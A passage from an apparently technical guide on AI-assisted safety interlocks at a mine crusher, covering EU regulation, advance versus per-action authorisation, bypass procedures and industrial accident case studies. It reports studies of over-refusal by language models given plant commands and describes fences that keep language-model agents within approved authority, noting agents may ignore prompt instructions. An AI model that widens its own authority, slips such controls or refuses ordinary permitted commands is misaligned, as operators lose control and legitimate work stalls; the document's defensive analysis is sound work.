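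The Machinery Regulation will lack these AI-specific requirements from 20 January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, perhaps more than eighteen months later. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products that stayed in Section A, such as lifts and toys, to the same date in August 2028, so the move to Section B did not by itself cause the delay. In the meantime, manufacturers must still assess and reduce risks, and notified bodies must still examine products where the Regulation requires it.

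The move makes the later protection less certain. If the Commission misses the deadline, or the Parliament or the Council objects to the delegated act, the AI Act's requirements will not automatically apply to machinery instead. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their products meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. Another weakness of this temporary arrangement is that those requirements do not exist until the Commission adds them. Ståhl and Romani similarly say that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. Manufacturers may follow the standards anyway, but workers would find it harder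 to hold a careless manufacturer to them.

Some duties may also no longer apply. The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers companies that use high-risk systems. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The Machinery Regulation mainly covers the companies that make and sell equipment, though national workplace law may require employers to give the same notice.

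Ståhl and Romani also warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The European Union has already clarified the definition: a system has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A brake meant to prevent collisions still meets that test. The definition still includes components whose failure would endanger people, whatever their purpose, so a supplier can't avoid it just by marketing a safety system as a convenience.

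### Critical infrastructure

The AI Act still directly covers AI safety components of critical infrastructure, and its high-risk rules apply to them from 2 December 2027, eight months before the deadline for machinery. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, lists this infrastructure as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Mines and factories are not listed in their own right.

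An AI system that shuts a valve to prevent a gas supply pipeline from bursting could therefore come under the AI Act directly, while the crusher camera would follow the route for machinery. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, an infrastructure system qualifies under the Commission's draft guidelines only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. A model that only forecasts demand or improves efficiency would not qualify. A company that runs both a mine and a public electricity supply may have to deal with both regimes.

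### What existing certificates cover

A few AI-based safety devices already have certificates, and buyers need to check what the certificates cover. Invanta's SIL 1 certificate is for the camera sensor, not a complete interlock, and it does not establish that the sensor would recognise people in the dust at a particular crusher.

A SIL certificate is also different from approval under the Machinery Regulation, because the EU's conformity assessment covers all the legal requirements that apply to the product. A manufacturer may use the certificate as evidence but still has to complete the assessment.

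Before relying on a certified AI camera, the crusher site should obtain the certificate and the assessor's report and check:

- the version of the network and its settings
- the permitted distances, lighting, dust and postures
- whether the assessor examined how often the network misses people, or only the electronics and the development process
- which outputs the certificate covers, since a certified warning light is not a certified stop
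- the conditions that the manufacturer leaves to the installer

If the certificate covers only clear air, the site can't use it as evidence of the camera's miss rate in dust. The site senior executive would then have to rely on the staged entries for that evidence, or keep the belt stopped whenever the air is dusty.

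## Authorising automatic actions during operation

The site has to decide beforehand which actions the equipment may take automatically. When the site senior executive approves the crusher's interlock, the approval covers every stop the interlock makes with the approved settings. If the camera detects a person, the safety controller opens the contactor without further approval. Other actions, such as restarting the belt, need a person's decision each time.

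### Approval in advance and approval each time

Under advance authorisation, people approve a rule, and the equipment acts by itself whenever the rule's condition is met. The approval must name the condition, the action and the settings. Under case-by-case authorisation, the system proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it. Operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant worked this way during the model's trial.

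A protective stop can't depend on a person approving it first. Suppose an operator takes five seconds to notice a request, check the camera image and press a button. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 8 metres in that time, and another 3 metres while the belt stops. The danger zone would have to begin about 11 metres from the belt, and the operator would still miss some requests.

A physics laboratory uses both kinds of authorisation. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes and runs programs for a trapped-ion experiment. A gate checks only how each program would affect the hardware. The agent handles routine measurements alone, and the operator approves the few actions that cannot be undone, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. Mistakes in the laboratory mostly waste time, but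 a mine can also reserve its operators' attention for the few decisions that are hard to undo.

Advance approval applies only to the rule that people approved. Liu and colleagues, whose agent wrote the program for a model sorting conveyor, envisage agents that rewrite control programs whenever requirements change. An executive's approval of the original program would not cover the rewritten versions.

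### Why automation may stop the belt but not start it

Sites usually let automation stop equipment on its own but want a person to start it, raise a limit or disable protection. The main reason is that a wrong start can kill someone, while a false stop at a crusher loses some production.

Suppose the camera alone could restart the belt after a trip, and that everyone who enters is still there at restart, out of the scanner's view. If someone enters every two years and the camera misses one person in ten, the belt would start with someone in danger once every 20 years. If one such start in five is fatal, restarts would cause 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 deaths a year, a hundred times the site's target. The same miss rate is acceptable for stopping the belt because the scanner detects most of the people the camera misses.

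The errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. A false stop is obvious because the belt stops, but a disabled sensor may make no visible difference until someone enters the zone, perhaps two years later.

Raising a limit can weaken protection even if nobody changes the interlock. If the brake slows the belt at a constant rate, a belt running 10% faster takes 1.65 seconds to stop instead of 1.5. The total response time rises from 1.85 to 2 seconds. A person walks 3.2 metres in that time, so the 3-metre zone is too small.

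*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging industrial advice from language models, applies the same asymmetry to a model's authority. It has three levels of authority: giving advice only, proposing limited corrections for a person to approve, and proposing actions from a fixed set within fixed operating limits. A model's authority can narrow during an incident, for example because a sensor has become unreliable, but the model can't widen it by claiming to need more. The framework also counts checking a reading, holding and escalating to a person as valid actions, so a model doesn't lose marks for declining to act without good evidence. Misra and colleagues have published the framework and two example plants, but no results for any model.

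### An authority table for the conveyor

The table below assumes that the site also uses a learned controller to set the belt's speed.

| Action | Automation that may do it alone | People who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the belt | Scanner, camera, dust sensor, and the safety controller if it loses a signal | Anyone on site, with an emergency stop | None |
| Slow the belt, or speed it up again | Learned speed controller | Control-room operator | Only within the approved speed range |
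| Reset a trip | None | Trained operator | The operator has checked the zone |
| Restart the belt | None | Control-room operator | Someone has reset the trip |
| Change a detection threshold, the zone or the top speed | None | Safety engineer, with the executive's approval | New tests support the change |
| Bypass a device | None | A person the executive has named | For a limited time, with other protection in place |

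The learned controller may increase the belt's speed within the approved range without further approval. This counts as advance authorisation, provided that the site measured the belt's stopping time at the top of that range. The usual asymmetry between protective actions and those that add risk therefore still holds. Slowing the belt doesn't count as protection, because a slow belt can still pull someone into the crusher.

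The table has no row for a language-model agent. An agent may draft a request for any of these actions, but a person or an approved rule has to authorise it. The site should enforce this in the controller, since an agent can misread or ignore an instruction in its prompt. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a laboratory coating machine that works this way. Commands from the agent and from the operator's panel go through the same interlocks, so the agent can't perform any action that the panel can't. Nobody has tested that safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. At the crusher, the agent also needs its own identity in the log.

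### US rules on methane and moving machines

Some mining laws require automatic action. Methane is the simplest case because a conventional sensor can measure it directly. It becomes explosive in air at a concentration of about 5%.

Section 75.342 of the US mine safety regulations requires methane monitors on machines that cut or load coal underground. At 1.0% methane, the monitor must give a warning visible to someone who can switch the machine off. At 2.0%, it must automatically cut power to electric equipment or shut down diesel machines. It must do the same if it is not working properly.

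Under section 75.323 (eCFR, *Actions for excessive methane*), people at the mine must cut power to electrical equipment in the affected area once methane reaches 1.0%, before the monitor cuts it automatically at 2.0%. The automatic cut therefore protects against people failing to act and gas rising too fast for them to respond. Section 75.323 exempts intrinsically safe gas monitoring systems, which carry too little energy to ignite methane. Switching those off would leave the crew unable to tell whether the gas was clearing.

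J. J. Keller's *Methane monitors (I-A mines)* (2026) gives a lower limit for one category of non-coal mines. The monitor must cut the power at 1.5% methane and prevent anyone from starting the equipment.

The second US rule concerns continuous mining machines, which cut coal with a rotating drum. *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015), issued by the federal mine safety agency, MSHA, required most of these machines to carry a system that detects nearby miners. Under Section 75.1732, as reprinted by J. J. Keller, the system must first warn the miner by sound and light, and must make a machine that is travelling or repositioning "stop before contacting a miner".

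MSHA had proposed that the machine stop at least 3 feet from a miner. It dropped the fixed distance after mining companies and others argued that ground conditions, machine speed and sensor precision vary too much. The final rule specifies the result, and each mine has to set its stopping zone to achieve it. All four systems approved at the time relied on a device that miners wear, so they could not detect anyone without one. A camera can detect people who aren't wearing a device, but it can fail to recognise a person in plain view.

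The rule doesn't require an automatic stop while the machine is cutting. The operator, who steers by remote control, often has to stand close to it then, and MSHA concluded that a stopping zone could force the operator into the path of the vehicles that haul the coal away. It had also reviewed accidents from 1984 to 2013 and found 34 deaths around these machines that detection could have prevented. All of them happened while the machine was travelling or repositioning, so the exemption gives up little of the known benefit.

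If a part of the system on the machine fails, the machine must not move. The only exception is that the crew may drive it out of an unsafe place, such as under unsupported roof, for repair while it gives a warning signal. Without this exception, mechanics might have to work where the roof could fall.

### South Africa's collision rules

South Africa requires automatic braking on a wider range of vehicles. The Department of Mineral Resources' *Regulations Relating to Machinery and Equipment* (2015) cover trackless mobile machines, meaning self-propelled mining machines that don't run on rails. Where there is a significant risk of collision, the system has to act in this order:

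1. It detects a pedestrian or another machine nearby.
2. It warns the people involved.
3. If nobody acts to prevent the collision, it slows the machine to a safe speed.
4. It then applies the brakes without human intervention.

Most of the regulations took effect three months after they were published in February 2015. The department held back the clauses on slowing and braking diesel machines, which cover pedestrians underground and collisions between machines in open pits. Those clauses came into force on 21 December 2022 with no transition period (Creamer, 2023, *Trackless mobile machinery one of mining’s burning issues, ENSafrica webinar hears*). Mines recorded 17 deaths involving trackless machines in 2022 and 16 in 2021.

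At a briefing in October 2023, lawyers at the firm ENS set out the industry's objections, which Engineering News reported in *TMM anti-collision system regulations may have implications for mining equipment OEMs*. Many machines already in use had no such system, and fitting one could involve the vehicle maker, a separate supplier of the anti-collision equipment and a communications company. The lawyers expected testing at each mine to take much more time and money than it had for systems that only detect and warn. The legal duty falls on the employer, who depends on all these suppliers. A mine can ask for an exemption, but the body that enforces the rule also decides whether to grant one.

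One of the lawyers, Pieter Colyn, also objected that the rule takes control from people before anyone has shown that this is safer. The objection is weak where a driver has had a warning and done nothing, because the automatic brake then replaces inaction. It is stronger where braking can itself be dangerous, for instance when a truck brakes for no reason with another close behind. MSHA's accident review is the kind of evidence Colyn wanted, and it led the agency to limit automatic stops to certain movements.

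At the time of that briefing, the department was discussing the rule's effects with the industry. Edstrom (2026), in *Vehicle Intervention System First For Surface Mining*, reports that a system from the supplier Hexagon has since passed a validation programme run by the University of Pretoria. The system can cut a vehicle's propulsion, slow it and apply the brakes. According to the announcement, it was the first open-pit system of its kind to reach technology readiness level 4, an early stage on the usual nine-level scale, though Hexagon says it has had versions in working mines since 2018. It reached that level nearly four years after the braking clauses took effect, which supports the complaint that the law required the equipment before it was ready, at least for open pits.

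### When stopping is dangerous

Treating stopping and starting differently assumes that stopping is safe. That is true of the crusher's conveyor, but other equipment needs a more careful shutdown.

| Equipment | What an abrupt stop could do | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Main fan in an underground mine | Let gas build up and deprive people of fresh air | Keep the fan or a standby running, cut power to other machines and withdraw people |
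| Furnace | Leave hot metal or brickwork without cooling, if the cooling stops too | Cut the fuel and keep the cooling running |
| Hoist carrying people | Jolt the passengers and leave them hanging in the shaft | Slow down gently and continue to a landing, if the fault allows |
| Loaded truck going down a ramp | Make the truck skid, or overheat its brakes | Slow to a safe speed first, then brake and hold |

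Cutting the engine doesn't stop a truck going downhill, because gravity keeps it moving. The South African sequence of slowing before braking suits this case, and Hexagon's system also controls excess speed on ramps.

The authority table has to set permissions separately for each machine and each action. An AI that may stop a conveyor without a person's approval should not be allowed to stop a mine's main fan that way. Stopping the main fan needs a person's approval, but the standby fan can start automatically.

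### Losing permission partway through

Equipment can also lose its permission to act while it is moving, for example because a supervisor closes an area or an approval expires. Stopping halfway can create a new risk. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, therefore argues that automation teams must define approved exit states, the conditions equipment is left in when it abandons an action. Existing control standards and valve settings may already define some of these states, but engineers should check that they cover every stage of the action.

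*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a simulated 30-tonne excavator could respond when its approved dump site is closed during a job. The excavator's task was to lift a load of soil, swing round and dump it at the site. The researchers closed the site at ten different moments in each of four digging conditions, which gave 40 runs for each response. In the first response, the system checked permission only at the start, so the excavator carried on. In the second, the system froze the commanded position. In the third, it calculated a smooth stop that also curled the bucket back to hold the soil.

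| Response | Most soil dropped in the closed site, if it closed before dumping began | Most soil dropped, if it closed during dumping | Highest torque on the swing drive, as a share of its limit | Longest time to settle after a stop during the swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | Not measured | Not measured |
| Freeze | 0 | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 seconds |
| Planned stop | 0 | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 seconds |

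Freezing spilled slightly less soil than a planned stop during dumping, but it strained the machine much more during the swing. The loaded arm overshot and swung back by up to 24.9 degrees, compared with 0.05 degrees in a planned stop. A site might therefore approve freezing for dumping and a planned stop for swinging.

During the planned stop, the arm travelled up to 33 degrees further before it came to rest. That is acceptable when the only problem is a closed dumping site, but it could be fatal if a person is standing in the arc. Gill-Lakhowal points out that a loss of authority is different from a hazard, and that an action can be physically safe yet unauthorised. The excavator needs a separate emergency stop to protect people.

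The simulation also left out the time the computer needed to work out the stop, typically 0.14 seconds. Heydari Shahna and colleagues paused the excavator during this calculation, but a real machine would have kept moving.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the result with the approved plan. The site should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motor or valve. The excavator needed a new authorisation to resume, even after the site reopened. Sites should require this too, because the load, the people nearby and the reason for the task may have changed.

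### The same command in two plant states

Some companies and researchers are now connecting language models to industrial controllers, so that an operator can type a request in ordinary words. It is often impossible to judge from the wording alone whether a request is safe. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone reaching in, is clear, but dangerous when somebody's arm is breaking a beam.

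Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested this with 15 commands for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each command appeared in two plant states, one where the model should allow it and one where it should refuse. For example, opening an inlet valve is safe when the tank is half full but not when it is 96% full. A model got credit for a command only if it answered correctly for both states. The researchers gave four fairly small models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, the command alone, then the command with the safety rules, and finally the command with both the rules and the state of the plant. They asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

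| Model | Pairs right out of 15, command only | With rules | With rules and plant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Without the plant state, the two questions in a pair are identical, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same question must get one of them wrong. Guessing doesn't help on average, because a model that answers "allow" with probability *q* each time can expect *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 correct answer per pair. The three isolated successes in the middle columns came from random variation between answers. A far more capable model would face the same limit, because the questions don't contain the information it needs.

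The problem was not apparent from ordinary accuracy scores. Given only the command, Mistral Small, the larger model, refused all 50 combinations of command and state in the test, while Mistral 7B allowed them all. Because 33 of the combinations were unsafe, Mistral Small was right 33 times and Mistral 7B 17 times.

Once given the state, the models could answer correctly but didn't always do so. Llama still refused 94% of the combinations, and even the best model failed on two pairs. A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 right. This was inevitable because the same rules had supplied the expected answers, but it shows that the models had enough information. Where engineers can write the rule down, fixed code is better suited to making the decision.

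Giving a model the rules without the plant state helps with some commands. Mistral 7B refused 8 of 35 commands that specified a value outside the permitted range when it didn't have the rules, and 32 when it did. Filters that check only for harmful wording are much less useful. Llama Guard 3, one such filter, flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock.

Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of the rules and all of the commands themselves, and didn't run any command on real or simulated equipment. The readings they supplied were complete, current and clearly labelled. A working plant also has stale readings and faulty sensors, so these models would probably score lower there than they did in the tests that included plant state. Newer and larger models may do better.

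### What a check before execution must know

A command to start the crusher's conveyor can be routine or lethal, depending on whether a technician is still on the belt. Before passing on any such command, the check needs to know:

- the exact action, including its value and units
- every rule and limit that applies to it
- the current state of the plant, from sensors the site has validated, and the age of each reading
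- who is asking, and whether their authority covers this action and is still in force
- what people or other systems have changed recently

If the check can't establish one of these, it should hold the command and refer it to a person. The age of the readings matters because a person can cross the whole danger zone in two seconds. The check also has to cover later effects, since extra feed may be harmless now but overfill the crusher in ten minutes. Misra and colleagues therefore have the plant's engineers set the period the check covers, so the model can't shorten it to exclude a delayed consequence.

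*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a fixed check of this kind on a working air-handling plant that dries air for a test chamber. Language-model agents could change the plant's settings, but every command passed through the same code, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently made a change. The code also limited the size of each step and the total change over time. The limit on total change is necessary because 70 increases of 1% would double a speed. The code then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command.

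The agents brought the plant to its target in 12 of 14 live runs. This result measures how well they controlled the plant, but it is little evidence of whether the check would stop a dangerous command. Testing that would require giving the check commands it should reject.

A permission check can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the equipment moves. In some of their tests, Heydari Shahna and colleagues closed the dumping site half a second after the task was approved and about half a second before the excavator began. Systems that didn't recheck the permission delivered the full load to the closed site.

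*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) found the same weakness in software agents. An added check blocked 28 changes that the ordinary software would have made after the agent had lost its authority. A more careful agent could not have prevented these changes, because it had no turn in which to act between losing its authority and the change taking effect. The paper proposes confirming the authority and making the change in one indivisible step.

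The conveyor's safety controller should check the zone, the reset and the operator's authority as it closes the contactors. An earlier check in the chat interface can save the operator time, but it can't replace this one. The scanner and camera must also stay active while the belt is moving, because someone may step into the zone a second after it starts.

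## Overriding or bypassing the interlock

The crew at the crusher could keep the belt running by overriding the interlock or bypassing it. Overriding sets aside one decision, such as a stop triggered because the camera mistook a tarpaulin for a person. Bypassing disables the scanner, so it can't stop the belt for anyone until somebody reconnects it. Someone who overrides a stop can look at the zone first, but a bypass also affects people who arrive later, when whoever approved it may have gone home.

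Some bypasses are harder to recognise than a wire across a sensor's contacts. With an AI camera, a technician can get the same result by raising the confidence threshold until the network hardly ever reports a person, or by masking the part of the image where false alarms occur. The site should treat any change that keeps the interlock from responding to a person as a bypass, whatever the setting is called. An operator who cancels every stop out of habit has also bypassed the interlock.

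### The bypass procedure

Suppose the scanner needs a new window and the crusher has a backlog of rock. The safest course is to stop the belt for the repair. If the site wants to keep it running, it should work through these steps in order:

1. **Reason.** The technician writes down what is wrong with the scanner and why the repair can't wait for a planned stop.
2. **Risk assessment.** An engineer works out what the scanner protects against, what protection remains, and whether the repair itself will bring people closer to the belt.
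3. **Substitute protection.** Before the bypass begins, the crew locks the access gate and posts an attendant at an emergency stop, with no other duties.
4. **Approval.** A person whom the site senior executive has named, and who doesn't answer for production, approves the bypass.
5. **Time limit.** The safety controller ends the bypass after eight hours. If the scanner still isn't sending its "clear" signal, the belt stops.
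6. **Visible indication.** A lamp at the belt and a message on the operator's screen stay on throughout, and each shift tells the next one about the bypass.
7. **Removal.** The technician takes out the bypass, including any temporary wiring, and restores the approved settings.
8. **Proof of restoration.** With nobody near the belt, the technician puts a test object in the scanner's zone and confirms that the contactor opens and the belt stops. A second person checks the result before the attendant leaves.

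The 2016 edition of the IEC 61511 standard lets a process keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. It also requires the site to set a maximum bypass time. The American version requires a key lock or password on bypass switches. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires chemical plants that handle highly hazardous substances to review the safety of changes before making them.

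A password controls who can start a bypass, but it doesn't provide substitute protection or end the bypass. Approval from outside production matters because the people with the most reason to want a bypass are usually those who have fallen behind schedule.

### What a bypass costs at the crusher

With the scanner bypassed, only the camera can detect a person, and it misses one in ten. The death rate rises to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, a hundred times the target. A bypass of eight hours adds 0.01 × 8 / 8,760 = 0.000009 expected deaths, or 9% of the site's annual target.

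| Length of bypass | Protection that remains | Added expected deaths | Share of the yearly target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Camera, and an attendant who fails one time in ten | 0.0000009 | 1% |
| 8 hours | Camera | 0.000009 | 9% |
| 8 hours | None, because the camera is off too | 0.00009 | 91% |
| 30 days | Camera | 0.0008 | 8 times the target |

The first row assumes that the attendant is no more likely to fail when the camera does. That assumption would be false in thick dust, so the dust sensor has to stay in service during the bypass.

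A forgotten bypass does far more harm than a planned one. If the site forgets one bypass in a hundred and leaves it in place for 30 days, this adds an average of 0.000008 expected deaths per bypass, nearly doubling the risk from the planned eight hours. The controller should therefore end each bypass automatically.

The site can also allow only a few planned bypasses. If it tests the scanner twice a year, its protection fails on about 0.0006 of entries. That gives 0.00006 deaths a year, which is 0.00004 below the target. Four eight-hour bypasses with only the camera working would use up nearly all of that margin.

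These figures also assume that people enter the zone at the usual rate of once every two years. If a technician walks up to the running belt to repair the scanner, an entry is certain, and the chance of death in that single visit is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 200 times the yearly target. A bypass may therefore be tolerable while a part is on its way, but the belt has to stop before anyone goes in to fit it.

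### Sterigenics, 2004: a password given aloud

*Sterigenics* (2006), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), investigates an explosion at a plant in Ontario, California, that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic and highly flammable gas. A computer ran each sterilisation cycle and ended it with a series of "gas washes" to clear the chamber before anyone opened the door.

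On 19 August 2004, technicians were testing an empty chamber after a fault. They wanted it back in service and asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes. The supervisor agreed and told a technician the password. Minutes after the technician entered the password and opened the chamber door slightly, gas flowed through the ventilation system to a pollution-control device with an open flame. The flame travelled back along the duct and the chamber exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers, but nobody was there at the time.

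The supervisor was entitled to have the password but, like the technicians, mistakenly believed that the washes only removed gas absorbed by the products, so an empty chamber wouldn't need them. The first extraction removed at most 60% of the gas. The test had used 125 pounds, which left about 50 pounds in the chamber. CSB estimated the concentration at 18%, about seven times the lowest level that can burn. Of the ten employees its investigators interviewed, only managers and senior engineers understood this.

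This override of one cycle led directly to the explosion. The plant had no instrument to measure how much gas was in the chamber, so the technicians couldn't check their assumption. A sensor that kept the door shut until the gas had cleared would have protected them even from a supervisor's mistake.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008: a bypass that had become routine

Operators at Bayer's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, repeatedly bypassed an interlock during start-ups. The interlock kept a feed valve shut until the solvent in a vessel called the residue treater reached a minimum temperature. The hot solvent was supposed to break down methomyl, a pesticide ingredient, as fast as it entered the vessel. If the solvent was too cold, methomyl would build up and could decompose all at once.

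Operators said the heater could reach only about 130 °C, but the process needed 135 °C. Some therefore bypassed the interlock and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 °C short, and heat from the reaction made up the difference. Bresland and Vorderbrueggen, the CSB's chairman and lead investigator, said in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Statements* (2009) that the company had known about the heater problem for years without replacing the heater or analysing its effect on safety.

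On 28 August 2008, the crew was restarting the unit with a new control system. They bypassed the interlock as usual, but this time nobody had filled the vessel with solvent first. Someone had also left a steam valve closed, so the heater wasn't working. The vessel filled with a mixture containing at least 40% methomyl, but its emergency vents could handle less than 2%. The vessel exploded and killed two workers. The earlier bypasses had worked only because the solvent diluted the methomyl and absorbed the heat.

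The new control system required a password to bypass a safety interlock. Operators didn't have it, but the CSB found that supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could get past troublesome safety systems during start-up. A second interlock should have kept the valve shut until liquid was circulating, but programmers had left it bypassed. A colour-coded display showed the state of the safety interlocks, which suggests that displaying a bypass achieves little if people regard it as normal.

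The CSB concluded that bypassing the interlocks "directly resulted" in the runaway reaction. It also blamed poor training, faulty equipment and an inadequate check before start-up. The bypass still seems decisive, because an active temperature interlock would have kept the valve shut while the vessel was cold, and the crew would have had to find out why the vessel wasn't heating.

It is less clear how much managers knew. Bresland and Vorderbrueggen said in 2009 that operators "were required" to use the workaround. The final report, two years later, says that management was too far removed from daily operation to know that some operators bypassed critical interlocks. Managers could have known about the weak heater without knowing how operators coped with it. But they had reason to ask, because investigators had recommended revising the procedure for bypassing interlocks, including during start-up,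 after a fatal explosion in the same unit under a previous owner in 1993.

### Upper Big Branch, 2010: a bridged methane monitor

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. About two months earlier, workers there had wired around the methane monitor on a continuous mining machine so that the machine could run without the monitor cutting its power. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct federal safety inspectors, and the conduct in that case included having the monitor disabled.

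No password was involved. Under the federal methane rules, nobody at the mine, including the superintendent, could authorise cutting coal without a working monitor, so the order was unlawful.

The bridged monitor didn't cause the explosion. MSHA traced the ignition to the longwall shearer, a different cutting machine in another part of the mine, and found that coal dust had turned a methane ignition into a much larger explosion. The bridging is better evidence of how the mine treated its safeguards than of the effects of a bypass. Even an interlock with excellent password control can be bypassed with a piece of wire, so the site also has to inspect the wiring and test the interlock's complete function.

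### When the hazard analysis assumes the interlock is on

At both chemical plants, engineers had considered the dangerous event and dismissed it because they expected an automatic control to prevent it. Sterigenics' predecessor listed "door opening with EO [ethylene oxide] inside sterilizer" in its 1993 hazard analysis and gave the consequence as "no effect". Bayer's team assumed in its 2005 analysis that the temperature interlock would work as intended. The team didn't know that operators bypassed the interlock, although it noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system.

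CSB therefore recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses examine the deliberate bypassing of safeguards in each scenario. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017), Bayer had revised its policy and training by July 2011 but needed longer to update the analyses at all its US plants. The crusher's safety case has the same gap as Bayer's earlier analyses. It gives the scanner a PFD of 0.01 but sets no limit on how many hours a year the scanner may be out of service. It should set one, and the site should compare actual bypasses with that limit.

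### How often people defeat guards

A 2006 survey by HVBG, then the umbrella body of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that people had defeated about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time. HVBG linked roughly a quarter of machine accidents to the practice. Both figures are twenty years old and come from estimates by people who work in safety, not counts by inspectors. The rate for other equipment, such as mine conveyors, could be much higher or lower.

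Even a much lower rate would matter at the crusher. If the crew defeated the scanner on one day in ten, the protection would fail on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109 of entries, almost eleven times the limit.

The reasons in the German survey were mostly practical. Guards slowed the work, blocked the view, or made some machines hard to set up or clear of faults. Bayer's operators likewise had a heater that couldn't meet the interlock's condition. Discipline won't solve a problem like that for long, because the crew still has to get the machine running.

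A designer can sometimes provide a safer way to do the same job. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a machine that has to run with a protective device disabled needs a special mode for doing so. That mode must lock out the other modes and let dangerous parts move only while somebody holds down a control, and only under conditions of reduced risk, such as low speed. At the crusher, a mode that moves the belt slowly while a worker holds a button could help the crew clear blockages without defeating the scanner. The worker holding the button would have to be out of reach of the belt and have a full view of it.

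### Whether a person should be able to overrule the system

One argument for letting people override the interlock is that they may have information the system lacks, such as that a crane will pass over the belt this afternoon. The network that interprets the camera images may also fail on a scene that any worker would understand. A second argument is that people, unlike a network, can be held to account for a decision. If operators are to bear responsibility, it seems unfair to deny them control.

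A person's judgement may be worse than the system's. At Bayer, a high-level trip kept stopping the centrifuges, which separate crystals from liquid. The operators linked the trip to an electrical fault and bypassed it, but it was responding to a real problem. Methomyl that should have crystallised was still dissolved in the liquid, and it later reached the vessel that exploded.

Experiments suggest that whether people improve on an AI's decisions depends on which of them is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people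 alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. The people who were better at the task also seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI. None of this was measured on conveyor operators, but it is a reason to test whether their interventions help rather than assume that they do.

At the crusher, even a fairly careful operator would do harm by cancelling stops. Suppose the operator checks the camera image after each stop and can restart the belt at once if the stop seems false. If the operator mistakes a real person for a false alarm one time in ten, the protection fails on 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.1009 of entries. The death rate rises to about 0.01 a year, the same as if the site had bypassed the scanner permanently. Even if the operator made this mistake only one time in a thousand, the risk would double.

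Experience would give the operator little warning of this, because over 98% of stops are false. An operator who cancelled every stop without looking would almost always be right.

The case for override is much stronger when the person wants to add protection. Anyone who sees danger should be able to stop the belt, even if the camera detects no one in the zone. Operators should also be able to take over from a learned speed controller, provided the interlock stays active. Where stopping is dangerous, as with a mine's main fan, a trained person may need the authority to keep the equipment running despite an automatic trip. The site should decide in advance when this is allowed and what must happen meanwhile, such as withdrawing people from the mine.

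The point about responsibility has some merit, but it doesn't require a cancel button. An operator with two seconds to judge a blurred image has little control over the outcome. The engineer who set the zone and the executive who approved it had months to decide, so it's more reasonable to hold them responsible for the interlock's automatic actions.

### Handing control between AI and operator

Taking over from an AI has its own risks. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a transfer of control can fail in nuclear plants where people and AI share control, or where the AI controls the process and a person supervises. The AI may request help too late, or fail to detect that it needs any. The operator may take over without understanding the current state of the plant, or start to take over and not finish. A person may also hand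 a process back to an AI that is still showing signs of a fault.

This is an analysis of possible failures, with no experiment to measure how often each occurs. Mascherona and colleagues give a real example from Arkansas Nuclear One in the United States in 2010. Staff didn't properly complete the switch from automatic to manual rod control, and the reactor's power rose too far within about 40 seconds.

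In a driving simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A safe design has to allow for the slowest response, which an average would hide. In 25.7 seconds, someone could walk 41 metres, far more than the depth of the crusher's danger zone.

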